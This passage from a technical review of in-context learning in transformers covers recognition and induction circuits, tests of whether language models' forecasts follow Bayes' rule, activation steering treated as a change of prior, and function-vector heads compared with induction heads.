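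Park and colleagues also fitted a weighted average of the four strategies' forecasts to each model's forecasts, using only sequences from training chains. The fit was nearly perfect, and the same weights predicted how the model's error on new chains would rise and fall during training. They interpret this as competition between algorithms inside the network. A good fit to the outputs is only indirect evidence for that, but they also found preliminary evidence inside the models. They could reconstruct the training chains' transition matrices from MLP neurons when a model used recognition, but not when it used bigram estimation.

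### Two circuits that share a first step

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) traced the circuits behind the four strategies. The transformers had two layers, each with an attention part and an MLP, and a residual stream of 64 numbers. The training chains had ten states and were drawn from the flat prior. Sequences were up to 256 tokens long, and the main experiments used 8 to 1,024 chains.

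They wrote down an exact Bayesian predictor for three of the strategies and an approximate one for unigram estimation, then measured the KL divergence between each predictor's forecasts and the model's throughout training. They averaged the divergence with equal weight on sequences from training chains and sequences from new chains. At almost every point, the model was close to one of the four predictors. All models started near unigram estimation. Models trained on few chains then moved to unigram recognition and gradually to bigram recognition, while those trained on many chains jumped to bigram estimation.

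As in the two-chain example, recognition needs a much shorter prompt than estimation. With 128 known chains, the ideal recognition predictor nearly reaches its best performance within about 100 tokens. The ideal estimation predictor needs about 10,000 tokens to perform comparably.

In both bigram strategies, the first attention layer acts as a previous-token head. The second layer shows the attention pattern of a statistical induction head in bigram estimation, but spreads its attention widely over the sequence in bigram recognition.

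To identify the rest of each circuit, Gibson and colleagues divided the network into 23 connections between components. They mean-ablated one connection at a time and measured how much the forecasts changed. They then ablated all the unimportant connections together to check that the remaining circuit still worked. The induction circuit sends its queries, keys and values mainly through the first MLP. The textbook version doesn't need an MLP there, but the matching and averaging are the same.

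The recognition circuit works in three steps:

1. **Encode.** The first attention layer brings in the preceding token, and the first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring tokens into a vector λ.
2. **Pool.** The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence.
3. **Decode.** The second MLP combines the average with the current token and produces the forecast.

In symbols, with s_i for the token at position i:

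φ_n = (1/n) Σ_i λ(s_{i−1}, s_i),  forecast = ψ(s_n, φ_n)

Gibson and colleagues call the average φ a task vector, because it encodes which chain the model has to continue.

Averaging over pairs is a natural way to apply Bayes' rule here. Apart from the first token, the log probability of a sequence under a given chain is a sum of terms, one for each transition:

log p(prompt | chain) = Σ_i log p(s_i | s_{i−1}, chain)

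For the two chains above, λ could be +1 for a move in chain 1's direction, −1 for a move in chain 2's, and 0 when the token stays the same. Multiplying the average by the number of pairs then gives the difference in moves that determines the odds. A vector with more components can separate many chains in a similar way.

The circuit needs the first MLP because the encoding has to be nonlinear. If each pair's vector were the sum of one vector for its first token and another for its second, the pairs "ab" and "ba" would have the same average as "aa" and "bb", since both sets contain each token once in first place and once in second. The average would preserve token frequencies but lose the transitions.

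#### Evidence that the vector identifies the source

The most direct evidence comes from activation patching. In a model trained on 128 chains, Gibson and colleagues recorded φ on sequences from one chain, B, and inserted it into runs on sequences from a different chain, A. The model then applied chain B's transition matrix to the current token in the sequence from A. The inserted vector therefore determined which chain the second MLP used, while the current token reached the MLP through a separate path. Replacing the first attention layer's average in the unigram recognition circuit had a similar effect.

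Gibson and colleagues also estimated how much information φ carries about the identity of the chain. For K equally common chains, the maximum is log₂ K bits, or 5 bits for 32 chains. The estimate rose towards this limit during training. It relies on a Gaussian approximation. They left out the model with 64 chains, whose estimate fell late in training, probably because of a fault in the method.

Neither result distinguishes a posterior over chains from a record of how often each transition occurred, since the later layers could infer the chain from that record. Gibson and colleagues therefore trained linear decoders to read either the chain's identity or the transition frequencies from φ. Because the two kinds of information overlap, they also tested how much about each could be decoded from a vector optimised for the other. When the number of chains was small enough for the model's width,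 the decoders recovered more about the chain's identity from φ than from a vector optimised for transition frequencies. The decoders did not recover more about the transition frequencies from φ than from a vector optimised for identity at any setting. Gibson and colleagues conclude that φ represents the posterior over chains.

This is the kind of internal evidence for recognition that the tests in the previous section require. It also shows that a transformer can recognise a familiar source without an induction head. The circuit diagram is less complete for models trained on 64 or 128 chains. The traced connections alone did not reproduce these models' performance well, and adding single connections helped only a little, but patching φ still changed the forecast as expected.

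### Why the strategy depends on the number of chains

Gibson and colleagues report two thresholds in the number of training chains. Below about 94, a model goes straight from unigram estimation to recognition and never forms an induction circuit. Between about 94 and about 7,000, it forms the induction circuit first and generalises to new chains, but with enough training it memorises the training chains and loses much of that ability. Above about 7,000, they expect the model to keep the induction circuit indefinitely.

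#### The race at the lower threshold

They attribute the lower threshold to a race between circuits, which they call kinetic competition. As a simplified picture, suppose that the model's forecast is a weighted average of the forecasts from two circuits:

forecast = g × estimation + (1 − g) × recognition

If estimation gives the correct token a probability of 0.3 and recognition gives it 0.2, training increases g, estimation's share of the forecast. Each circuit's learning signal is proportional to its share, so when g reaches 0.9, the recognition circuit's signal is multiplied by only 0.1. A small early lead can therefore decide which circuit develops, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

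Recognition takes longer to learn when there are more chains to tell apart, but the induction circuit forms after about the same number of training steps however many chains there are. At the threshold, whether the induction circuit formed depended on the random starting weights. In 64 runs with 94 chains, models either formed it early or did not form it within 50,000 steps.

Gibson and colleagues tested the explanation by changing how fast each circuit was learned. In one experiment, they cut the gradient on previous-token attention in the first layer to a tenth, which slowed learning of the induction circuit and roughly doubled the threshold. In the other, they gave the second MLP a learned label for the true chain, which sped up memorisation and raised the threshold about tenfold. In further checks, each change mainly affected the intended circuit.

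Cutting the gradient has the smaller effect but gives cleaner evidence for a race, because it changes how fast the circuit develops without changing what the network can compute. Supplying the label changes both the speed of learning and the problem itself, since the network no longer needs to identify the chain from the prompt.

#### How the induction circuit gets started

How quickly the induction circuit forms depends on weak signals early in training. Gibson and colleagues analysed these signals in an attention-only network trained on an unlimited supply of chains. Using the symmetry between tokens, they reduced the network's content matching and output to eight parameters, plus learned preferences for relative positions. The transition to bigram estimation depended mainly on the first layer's attention to the preceding token and the second layer's matching.

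The data slightly favours both attending to the previous token and matching. For a random ten-state chain, the probability of being back in the same state after two steps averages about 10.8%, compared with 10% if every state were equally likely. The next token is therefore slightly more likely to repeat the token before the current one, so attending to that token helps a little even before any matching exists. A similar small correlation favours matching, and it adds up over the whole sequence, so matching grows faster at first. This agrees with the order that Muşat and colleagues proved for their simplified task.

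To test this, Gibson and colleagues replaced the second-to-last token of each sequence with a randomly resampled one, which removed the direct push towards previous-token attention. That attention then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, as the theory predicts when only the interaction with matching drives the growth. The theory also predicts how the time to form the circuit depends on sequence length. This prediction held for networks trained with plain gradient descent and a simple positional encoding, but failed for the optimiser and encoding used in their main transformer.

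#### The capacity limit at the upper threshold

The figure of 7,000 chains is an extrapolation. For increasing numbers of chains, Gibson and colleagues measured the time between the appearance of the induction circuit and the point where the training loss fell below that of bigram estimation, which is possible only with some memorisation. This interval grew roughly as

1 / (7,000 − K)²

so halving the distance to the threshold quadruples the wait. A separate measure supports a limit of this order. From about 256 chains upwards, models memorised only some of their chains, and the memorised fraction fell in a line that would reach zero at about 5,000. Neither measure shows that a model above the threshold would never memorise any chains, however long its training.

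They suggest that the limit comes from capacity. A ten-state chain has 90 free probabilities, so 7,000 chains have 630,000. The network has only about 90,000 weights, based on the dimensions they give.

To locate the bottleneck, they built a stripped-down version of the recognition circuit that receives the token pairs directly, averages their encodings and decodes the result. A deeper encoder barely changed the number of chains at which recognition lost its advantage over bigram estimation. Removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers reduced that number about tenfold. The number also increased steeply with the length of the task vector. Storing the chains and retrieving the right probabilities is therefore harder than working out which chain produced a sequence.

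#### Comparing the thresholds

The two thresholds help reconcile earlier explanations. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization during in-context learning* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) emphasised the speed of learning, while others proposed a limit on capacity. Gibson and colleagues argue that each explanation fits one of the thresholds. Another proposal, discussed later, treats the changes of strategy as a rational trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

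The regression threshold that Raventós and colleagues found looks more like the upper one. Below it, many of their models approached ridge regression and later returned to the training tasks. The models with between 94 and 7,000 chains behave the same way. The numbers don't carry over between the experiments, because a list of eight weights is much easier to store than a ten-state chain.

Capacity also seems to affect whether estimation appears. When Park and colleagues made the embedding four times as wide, models needed 1,024 chains, 16 times as many, before bigram estimation appeared. They suggest that the wider model learned the recognition strategies faster because it had more parameters for memorising the chains. With only two states per chain, even 2,048 chains were too few for bigram estimation to dominate. Raventós and colleagues also found that making their small transformer deeper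 or wider raised its threshold, though widening the larger one made no difference. These results suggest that a larger model trained on the same data is not necessarily more likely to estimate from the prompt.

### A recognition circuit that generalises

A model can do well on new chains without an induction head. Gibson and colleagues' stripped-down recognition circuit can't match the current token to earlier ones, yet it approached the accuracy of bigram estimation on new chains when they trained it on an unlimited supply of chains. The task vector needed at least about 100 numbers, enough to hold a frequency for each of the 100 possible transitions. The decoder can then read off the frequencies that apply to the current token.

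When the circuit was trained on only a few chains, it memorised them and did badly on new ones, even when the task vector was long enough to hold all the transition frequencies.

Gibson and colleagues saw the same result in the full transformer when they forced its second attention layer to attend equally to every position, which rules out an induction head. All four strategies, including bigram estimation, appeared once the residual stream had about 100 dimensions. Diffuse attention can therefore carry out recognition in one model and estimation in another, so accurate forecasts for a new source aren't enough to identify the circuit that produced them.

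Gibson and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks could also implement this mechanism, because it only needs to encode pairs, average them and decode the result. That might help explain how the LSTMs in Xie and colleagues' experiments learned from their prompts without attention heads.

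## Whether large language models' predictions follow Bayes' rule

For small transformers, researchers computed the exact Bayesian forecast for a prompt and compared the model with it. They can't do this for large language models because nobody can list the sources behind the training text. Instead, they have tested whether the models' predictions have properties that a Bayesian forecast should have whatever its prior, and have fitted Bayesian formulas to the models' learning curves.

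### A test that works for any prior

Tosses of a coin are exchangeable, which means that reordering a sequence of results doesn't change its probability. A Bayesian who treats the tosses this way gives the next toss and the one after it the same probability of heads. The Bayesian's forecasts then have the martingale property: the current forecast equals the average of the forecasts that would follow each possible result of the next toss, weighted by the probability of that result.

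Suppose the prior is flat and 3 of the first 5 tosses were heads. The forecast of heads is 4/7. Another head would raise it to 5/8 and a tail would lower it to 4/8, and the average is

4/7 × 5/8 + 3/7 × 4/8 = 4/7

Each toss changes the forecast, but the forecaster can't predict the direction of the change on average. The same is true of a pure frequency counter, which forecasts k/n after k heads in n tosses:

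k/n × (k+1)/(n+1) + (n−k)/n × k/(n+1) = k/n

Passing the test therefore doesn't show whether a model is using Bayesian inference or copying, but failing it is evidence against exact versions of both. A head that gives more weight to recent matches can also pass if each new toss reduces all the older weights by the same proportion. Its forecast depends on the order of the tosses, whereas a Bayesian forecast for exchangeable data does not.

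A predictor that follows Bayes' rule can also fail the test if its prior allows order to matter. For example, the earlier predictor whose hypotheses are two opposite Markov chains gives "a" a probability of 0.79 for the token after "a b c" but only 0.18 for the one after that. It fails the test even though it follows Bayes' rule exactly. Language models learn from text in which order nearly always matters, so they may keep some probability for ordered sources even when the prompt contains coin tosses. A failed test shows that the model doesn't treat the data as exchangeable, but it doesn't show that no prior could produce the model's forecasts.

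### The first test on large models

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) was the first paper to apply this property systematically to large language models. It illustrates why the property matters with a drug trial in which a company has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a model to generate the rest. If the model's predictions drift as it generates patients, the conclusion about the drug depends on how many patients it has generated.

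They tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3 in two sizes and GPT-3.5, and used GPT-4 in some experiments. The data were coin tosses, numbers from a Gaussian distribution, and short clinical records in which a disease had a probability of 0.7 with a certain symptom and 0.3 without it. Each model read some observations and then generated more, one at a time, with each new one added to its prompt. From many such continuations, Falck and colleagues computed three quantities:

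- **Average.** Later generated observations should have the same average as the first one.
- **Association.** A generated observation should be as strongly related to a distant later one as to the next one.
- **Spread.** The frequency of heads should vary between continuations, and this variation should shrink at the Bayesian rate as the model sees more real data.

They ran a Bayesian predictor through the same procedure and counted a model as failing the average or association test if its result fell outside the Bayesian predictor's 95% interval. The choice of prior hardly mattered with this much data. In one coin experiment, replacing the flat prior with one that strongly favoured tails moved the interval by only about 0.0001.

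| Data | Observed | Generated | Result on average and association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the interval, with GPT-4 the main exception |
| Coin tosses | 50 | 100 | More frequent failures |
| Gaussian numbers, mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Clear failures by every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Clinical records | 80 | 40 | Failures by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

The test of spread used a fair coin and short continuations. As the number of observed tosses grew, the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few tosses. Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. This test does not distinguish between the two accounts either, because they predict nearly the same spread. After 25 heads in 50 tosses, the standard deviation of the long-run frequency is 0.069 for a Bayesian with a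 flat prior and 0.070 for a pure frequency counter that generates its own continuations.

Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. This is right if the hypothesis is that the model is an exact Bayesian predictor of exchangeable data. But they acknowledge that a language model can at best approximate such a predictor, and that small errors accumulate over a long continuation. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. This could explain why the coin results got worse with longer continuations. It is less likely to explain the failures on Gaussian numbers and clinical records, because those continuations were shorter and Falck and colleagues removed outliers before computing their statistics.

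GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also instruction-tuned, which Falck and colleagues suggest may explain why both did worse on coins than the larger GPT-3. The Bayesian account's predictions follow from next-token training alone, so failures by models with further training are weaker evidence against the account.

### How much the departures cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors of exchangeable data. But they argue that a predictor should be judged by its loss, so departures from exact Bayesian prediction should be measured by the extra loss they cause.

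They divide a model's excess loss over the Bayesian forecast into two parts. One is what remains after averaging the model's forecasts over different orders of the same examples. The other is the loss added by using a single order. Suppose the Bayesian forecast of heads is 0.6, and the model gives 0.7 when the examples come in one order and 0.5 in another. The average matches the Bayesian forecast, so the first part is zero, but using either order alone adds about 0.03 bits of loss per prediction on average. This loss is small, even though the model fails any test that requires its forecasts to be identical across orders.

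Chlon and colleagues measured this excess for two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. After 256 random binary digits, the models' average log loss was 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction higher than that of a Bayesian forecast with half a pseudo-count for each symbol. With four symbols, the excess was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These figures include a 1% weight on equal probabilities for all symbols, which prevents an infinite loss when a model assigns almost no probability to a symbol that then appears.

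The low loss is compatible with the drift that Falck and colleagues found, because Chlon and colleagues scored single forecasts from given data, whereas Falck and colleagues fed each model its own output. A small error in one forecast can grow when the next forecast depends on it. A model could therefore be close enough to Bayesian for an ordinary few-shot prompt but still be unreliable for simulating the remaining data in a drug trial.

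#### Comparison with a frequency counter

Chlon and colleagues also asked whether simple counting would explain the model's forecasts as well as Bayes' rule does. With many examples it does, because the counting and Bayesian forecasts converge, so short prompts distinguish them best. The table shows the four-symbol results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with its forecasts averaged over different orders of the examples. A positive value in the last two columns means the model was closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the alternative.

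| Examples | Distance from Bayes (bits) | Advantage over pure counting (bits) | Advantage over add-one smoothing (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.762 | 0.012 |
| 16 | 0.050 | 0.084 | 0.004 |
| 64 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 256 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The 1% admixture limits the penalty for pure counting, which gives unseen symbols zero probability, so the size of the advantage depends partly on the choice of 1%. Still, these models clearly give such symbols some probability.

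Add-one smoothing, the Bayesian forecast under a flat prior, fits almost as well as the reference forecast. Induction circuits can also smooth their counts, so these results rule out only unsmoothed copying.

Chlon and colleagues could read the number of ones and the number of digits so far almost perfectly from the 7-billion-parameter model's activations. Patching the part of the activations that carried these counts from one prompt into a run on another restored 85–88% of the difference in the model's preference between 0 and 1. Random patches of the same size restored none. The model therefore uses the counts, but both a Bayesian predictor and a copying head need them for this task, so these tests don't distinguish between the two either.

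On prompts with pairs of numbers, the smaller model's forecasts became less certain in roughly the right circumstances but did not closely match the Bayesian forecast. A Bayesian who estimates the line through a few noisy points is uncertain about its slope, so the forecast should be less certain than one that treats the best-fitting line as the truth. After four examples, the model's forecast of the next digit was closer to the full Bayesian forecast than to the best-line forecast on 95% of prompts, but it was still 0.77 bits away from the Bayesian one. After 100 examples, it was 0.13 bits away.

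The order effects seem to come largely from how a transformer encodes position. Chlon and colleagues left the model's weights and the prompt unchanged but restarted the position numbers for each example. The variance between orders fell about 21-fold, while loss rose slightly. The same change badly hurt performance on a task where the first example had a special role, because the order carried information.

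#### More tests with coins

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, report that language models often start with a biased prior about a coin but update on the flips in a broadly Bayesian way. They attribute most of the remaining error to the prior. The flips in the prompt also influenced the models' predictions more than explicit instructions about the coin's bias did.

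*BayesBench* (2026) reports less favourable results. It showed models 100 flips, one per conversation turn, from coins with a heads probability of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and compared their forecasts with those of a Bayesian with a flat prior. Forecasts for the three coins diverged as the models saw more flips, but smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models' forecasts often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

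A mildly biased prior can't explain that overconfidence late in the sequence. After 75 heads in 100 flips, a flat prior gives a forecast of 0.745, and a prior with pseudo-counts close to zero raises it only to 0.75, the same forecast a frequency counter gives. Forecasts near 1 are therefore errors under both Bayesian updating and frequency counting, unless the model has a strong prior for coins that nearly always land the same way.

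### Reading the prior from a model's own continuations

Two forecasters can agree on the next coin toss but have different beliefs about the coin. If one knows that the coin is fair and the other considers every bias equally likely, both give heads a probability of one half before the first toss. But if each generates long sequences by sampling from its own forecasts, the first produces about half heads every time, while the second produces mostly heads in some sequences and mostly tails in others.

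*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses this fact to recover a model's beliefs. The method, predictive Monte Carlo, samples many long continuations from the model and estimates the hidden variable from each one. The estimates show the prior when the prompt is empty, and the posterior when a prompt is given. For a small transformer trained on flips of coins of every bias, the recovered prior was close to flat. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the recovered posterior was close to the exact Bayesian one.

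They then trained small transformers on fixed sets of sources from three families: urn draws, regressions and Markov chains. With few sources, the recovered prior matched the training sources. Varying the number of sources and the length of training shifted the recovered posteriors between the training sources and the whole family, much as it had shifted forecasts in the earlier experiments. This is better evidence for recognition than accurate forecasts alone, because a frequency counter's continuations would not cluster around eight particular regressions.

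The method's main weakness appears in the regression family, where a model trained on eight tasks received a prompt from a new task and the recovered posterior matched neither reference. Aswadi and colleagues can't tell whether the model's beliefs differ from both references or the method failed. The continuations can be interpreted as beliefs about an urn or a regression only if the model's forecasts converge as they would for exchangeable data, and no practical test can yet confirm this for a trained network.

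The same problem is more serious for language models, given the drift that Falck and colleagues observed. Aswadi and colleagues say they don't know whether the method transfers to language models, but they cite work on TabPFN, a transformer trained to make predictions from tables of data. TabPFN fails the martingale test and also violates a weaker condition, but uncertainty ranges built from its continuations contained the true values about as often as they should.

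### Bayesian scaling laws

Another approach asks whether Bayes' rule predicts how performance changes with the number of examples. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for the probability that a model gives to the next correct example after n examples of a task:

p = (ρ₁ P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂ P₂^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₁ P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂ P₂^(Kn))

Here ρ₁ is the prior probability of the task in the prompt, and P₁ is the probability this task gives each correct example. The values ρ₂ and P₂ are the same quantities for the competing tasks. K measures how much evidence the model extracts from an example. With K = 1, the formula reproduces the earlier forecasts for the two coins after successive heads. The formula treats all examples as identical, so it describes an average curve, not any particular prompt.

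Arora and colleagues tested it on small transformers that they trained on GINC, the artificial dataset of Xie and colleagues. They compared it with two power laws and a logistic curve, none of which comes from a theory of how the model learns. When they fitted the whole learning curve, all four did about equally well. When they fitted only the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had the lowest error:

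| Formula | Error on GINC, whole curve | Error on GINC, predicting the last 95% | Average error on seven language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

The fitted values also made sense on GINC. The priors were roughly equal, as in the training data, and K was generally higher for longer examples, which contain more evidence. When Arora and colleagues trained the models further on one of the five sources, the fitted prior shifted abruptly to that source, and larger models needed more of this training before the shift happened. Such checks are more informative than a small difference in error because the researchers knew the correct priors.

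This check isn't possible for the seven language models, which were Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The logistic curve had the lowest average error on them, but most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore say their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but don't prove that language models are Bayesian learners. They did not include a copying model among the alternatives.

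### Steering as a change of prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, extend the Bayesian curve to interventions on a model's activations. In one task, a model classifies sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples in the prompt rotate the three labels so that each sentiment gets another's label. At first the model is much more likely to give the ordinary labels, and it switches to the rotated ones only after many examples.

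They describe the switch by the log odds of the new labelling against the old one:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

The constant b is the log of the prior odds, N is the number of examples, m is the steering strength, and a is the effect of each unit of steering strength. The steering vector is the difference between the average activations with the rotated labels and those with the standard labels. On this account, examples add evidence while steering changes the prior, so their effects add together.

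With invented values of b = −6 and γ = 1, the new labelling becomes the more probable one after these numbers of examples:

| Steering term a·m | α = 0 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 8 | 64 |
| 0 | 6 | 36 |
| +2 | 4 | 16 |

Steering shifts the whole learning curve left or right. A sigmoid converts the log odds into a probability, so a few more examples near the crossing point can change the model's behaviour abruptly.

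The main experiments used yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement, with example answers that fitted a particular personality. Bigelow and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B with up to 128 examples. For each model and dataset, they fitted the four constants to 725 average probabilities, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 example counts. They then predicted the probabilities for steering strengths left out of the fit. Predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The correlation was 0.96 for relabelled sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.98 for the personality questions in the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

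The most distinctive result is that steering shifts the log odds by a constant. If steering had mainly made the model learn faster from each example, it would have changed the slope of the log odds instead. It also can't have worked just by favouring one word, since "Yes" was the matching answer to half the questions and "No" to the other half. But Bigelow and colleagues did not fit a rival formula in which steering changes the slope. A constant shift also doesn't identify a stored prior, because anything that adds a fixed amount to the log odds has the same effect.

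The steering result holds only for moderate steering strengths. Stronger steering moves the answers towards chance, even after many examples. Steering worked well in only one or a few layers of the models tested, and it had no clear effect on some other models, such as Phi-4-mini.

#### The exponent α

The evidence term is harder to justify from Bayes' rule. With independent examples, the log odds should grow in proportion to N, as they did with the two coins, which corresponds to α = 0. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge this and add α because earlier studies had found that the loss falls as a power law with the number of examples. A Bayesian could discount later examples as partly redundant, but α isn't derived from such a belief in the model. Part of the good fit therefore comes from an adjustment that doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. Other researchers have applied the same sigmoid model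 to random walks on hidden graphs, where the same question arises.

The correlation of 0.98 is also a fairly weak test of the curve's form. Bigelow and colleagues held out steering strengths, so they had already fitted the curve to every number of examples at other strengths. They also fitted averages over 100 prompts, which hide the effects of particular examples and their order. They note that the formula describes such averages better than the raw data.

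They did not compare their model with a copying model, and one could produce a similar curve. Suppose a head counts the labels of earlier sentences with the same sentiment as the current one, with pseudo-counts that favour the usual label at the start. After n consistent examples, the log odds of the new label are

log [(n + α₁) / α₂]

where α₁ is the pseudo-count for the new label and α₂ the total for the others. If α₁ is much smaller than α₂, the log odds start low and rise steeply, then more and more slowly. Over a limited range, a power of N with a small exponent has almost the same shape as a logarithm. With α free to vary, Bigelow and colleagues' formula can approximate this copying curve as well as the straight line that independent evidence would give.

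## Few-shot prompts: copying heads or heads that encode the task

Coin tosses and relabelled sentences suit a copying head because every possible answer has already appeared in the prompt. Many few-shot prompts are different:

> hot: cold, tall: short, big:

The answer, "small", appears nowhere in this prompt. A head that matches the last colon to the earlier ones attends to "cold" and "short" and raises the logits of both. A head that matches by similarity might pair "big" with "tall" and copy "short". To output "small", the network has to infer the relation between the words in each pair and apply it to "big". As with Marie Curie's nationality, copying could at most indicate what kind of word to expect.

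### Extracting a task vector and inserting it elsewhere

In 2023, two groups independently found that language models form a compact internal representation of the task in a few-shot prompt. Hendel and colleagues took it from the model's activations at the separator after the last input, such as the final colon above, and called it a task vector. Todd and colleagues built theirs from the outputs of particular attention heads and called it a function vector.

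Yin and Steinhardt followed Todd and colleagues' method. For each task, they ran the model on many few-shot prompts and averaged each head's output. They then shuffled the answers among the examples in each prompt, so that "hot" might be followed by "short", and the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Finally, they replaced one head's output in the shuffled run with its average from the normal runs and measured how much this helped:

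score = p(correct answer, head replaced) − p(correct answer, shuffled prompt)

For example, a head that raises the probability of "small" from 0.05 to 0.25 has a score of 0.20. The heads with the highest average scores across tasks are the function-vector (FV) heads. A task's vector is the sum of the average outputs of the top 2% of heads on that task. When Yin and Steinhardt added this vector to the residual stream a third of the way through the network, most models did about as well on shuffled prompts as on normal ones.

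A vector averaged over many antonym prompts can't contain the answer to each new word. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested more directly whether such vectors encode answers, using 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the difference between average activations with and without examples. When passed through the model's unembedding, even vectors that produced the right answer more than 90% of the time favoured an incoherent mixture of tokens. The vectors seem to specify the operation for later layers to perform, not the word to output.

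Nadaf also found that the vectors worked best on tasks the model could already partly do without examples (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 across the six models), which is consistent with task recognition.

### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

Yin and Steinhardt's 12 models were seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used 26 tasks to find the FV heads and 19 others to measure accuracy, with ten examples in each prompt. They identified induction heads by their attention on repeated random tokens.

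The two kinds of head are mostly distinct. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores are related. In most models, FV heads had higher induction scores than roughly 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the FV score. Removing a large share of the heads with the highest induction scores therefore removes many FV heads too.

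In their first ablations, Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of heads, ranked by either FV score or induction score. Removing FV heads did the most damage, but removing induction heads also did more than removing random ones. They then controlled for the overlap by sparing the top 2% of FV heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still did a lot of damage.

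Sparing heads that perform both functions doesn't show which function makes them useful, so the reverse control is important. Removing the FV heads sharply reduced accuracy even though the strongest induction heads were intact.

The difference between the two ablations grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. Conclusions from small models, where researchers can trace induction circuits completely, may therefore not apply to larger ones. FV scores showed no clear trend with size, so higher scores don't explain why larger models depend more on FV heads.

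#### Induction heads that become FV heads

The two kinds of head are also connected in training. Yin and Steinhardt examined seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time the induction heads appeared and kept rising as the FV heads strengthened.

Many heads that ended as FV heads had high induction scores early in training, which later declined. No head changed in the other direction. One explanation is that induction helps these heads develop the FV mechanism, which then replaces it because it handles few-shot prompts better. Another is that these heads keep performing induction alongside other functions, so their attention becomes more varied and their induction scores fall. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first because FV heads with low induction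 scores are important for accuracy, which would be surprising if the FV mechanism depended on induction. But some FV heads never had high induction scores, so not every FV head needs to go through an induction stage. Removing induction heads during training would test whether FV heads need them to develop.

### Why removing induction heads can still cause large losses

Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion after studying Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Removing even a small share of the induction heads reduced performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks by up to about 32%, bringing it close to chance. On language tasks, the same removal lowered few-shot performance to nearly the zero-shot level.

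The most likely reason for the disagreement is that some heads are both induction heads and FV heads. In Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, removing induction heads also reduced performance until they spared the FV heads. They conclude that earlier studies credited induction heads with effects that came from heads performing both functions. However, they did not test this on either of Crosbie and Shutova's models.

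The choice of metric helps explain why Yin and Steinhardt disagree with Olsson and colleagues, who relied mainly on token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy. But Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot performance, as Yin and Steinhardt did, so the metric can't explain why those two studies differ.

The tasks probably matter too. A head that matches and copies can complete a pattern whose answer is already in the prompt, but it can't produce an antonym that doesn't appear there. Classification is an intermediate case, because the possible labels appear in the prompt but the model still has to choose between them. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) separated identifying the possible labels from choosing the correct one in Llama, Qwen and Yi models. One score measured how much of a head's output lay in the directions of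 the possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative". The other measured how strongly the head favoured the correct label over the rest.

In Llama-3-8B, the top 10% of induction heads ranked on average in about the top 20% on the first score but only in the top 50% on the second. Yang and colleagues conclude that induction heads mainly identify the possible labels. Copying should have this effect when every label follows a colon. Without these heads, a model might no longer identify which words are possible answers, even if it could still classify the sentence. That would be consistent with the losses Crosbie and Shutova found, though their tasks and models were different.

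### How the examples produce a task representation

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced how information from separate examples reaches the last token of a prompt. They studied Gemma-2 2B on five tasks: copying a word, capitalizing it, putting a verb in the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. To block a connection between two positions, they replaced the information passing along it with activations from a prompt of random words.

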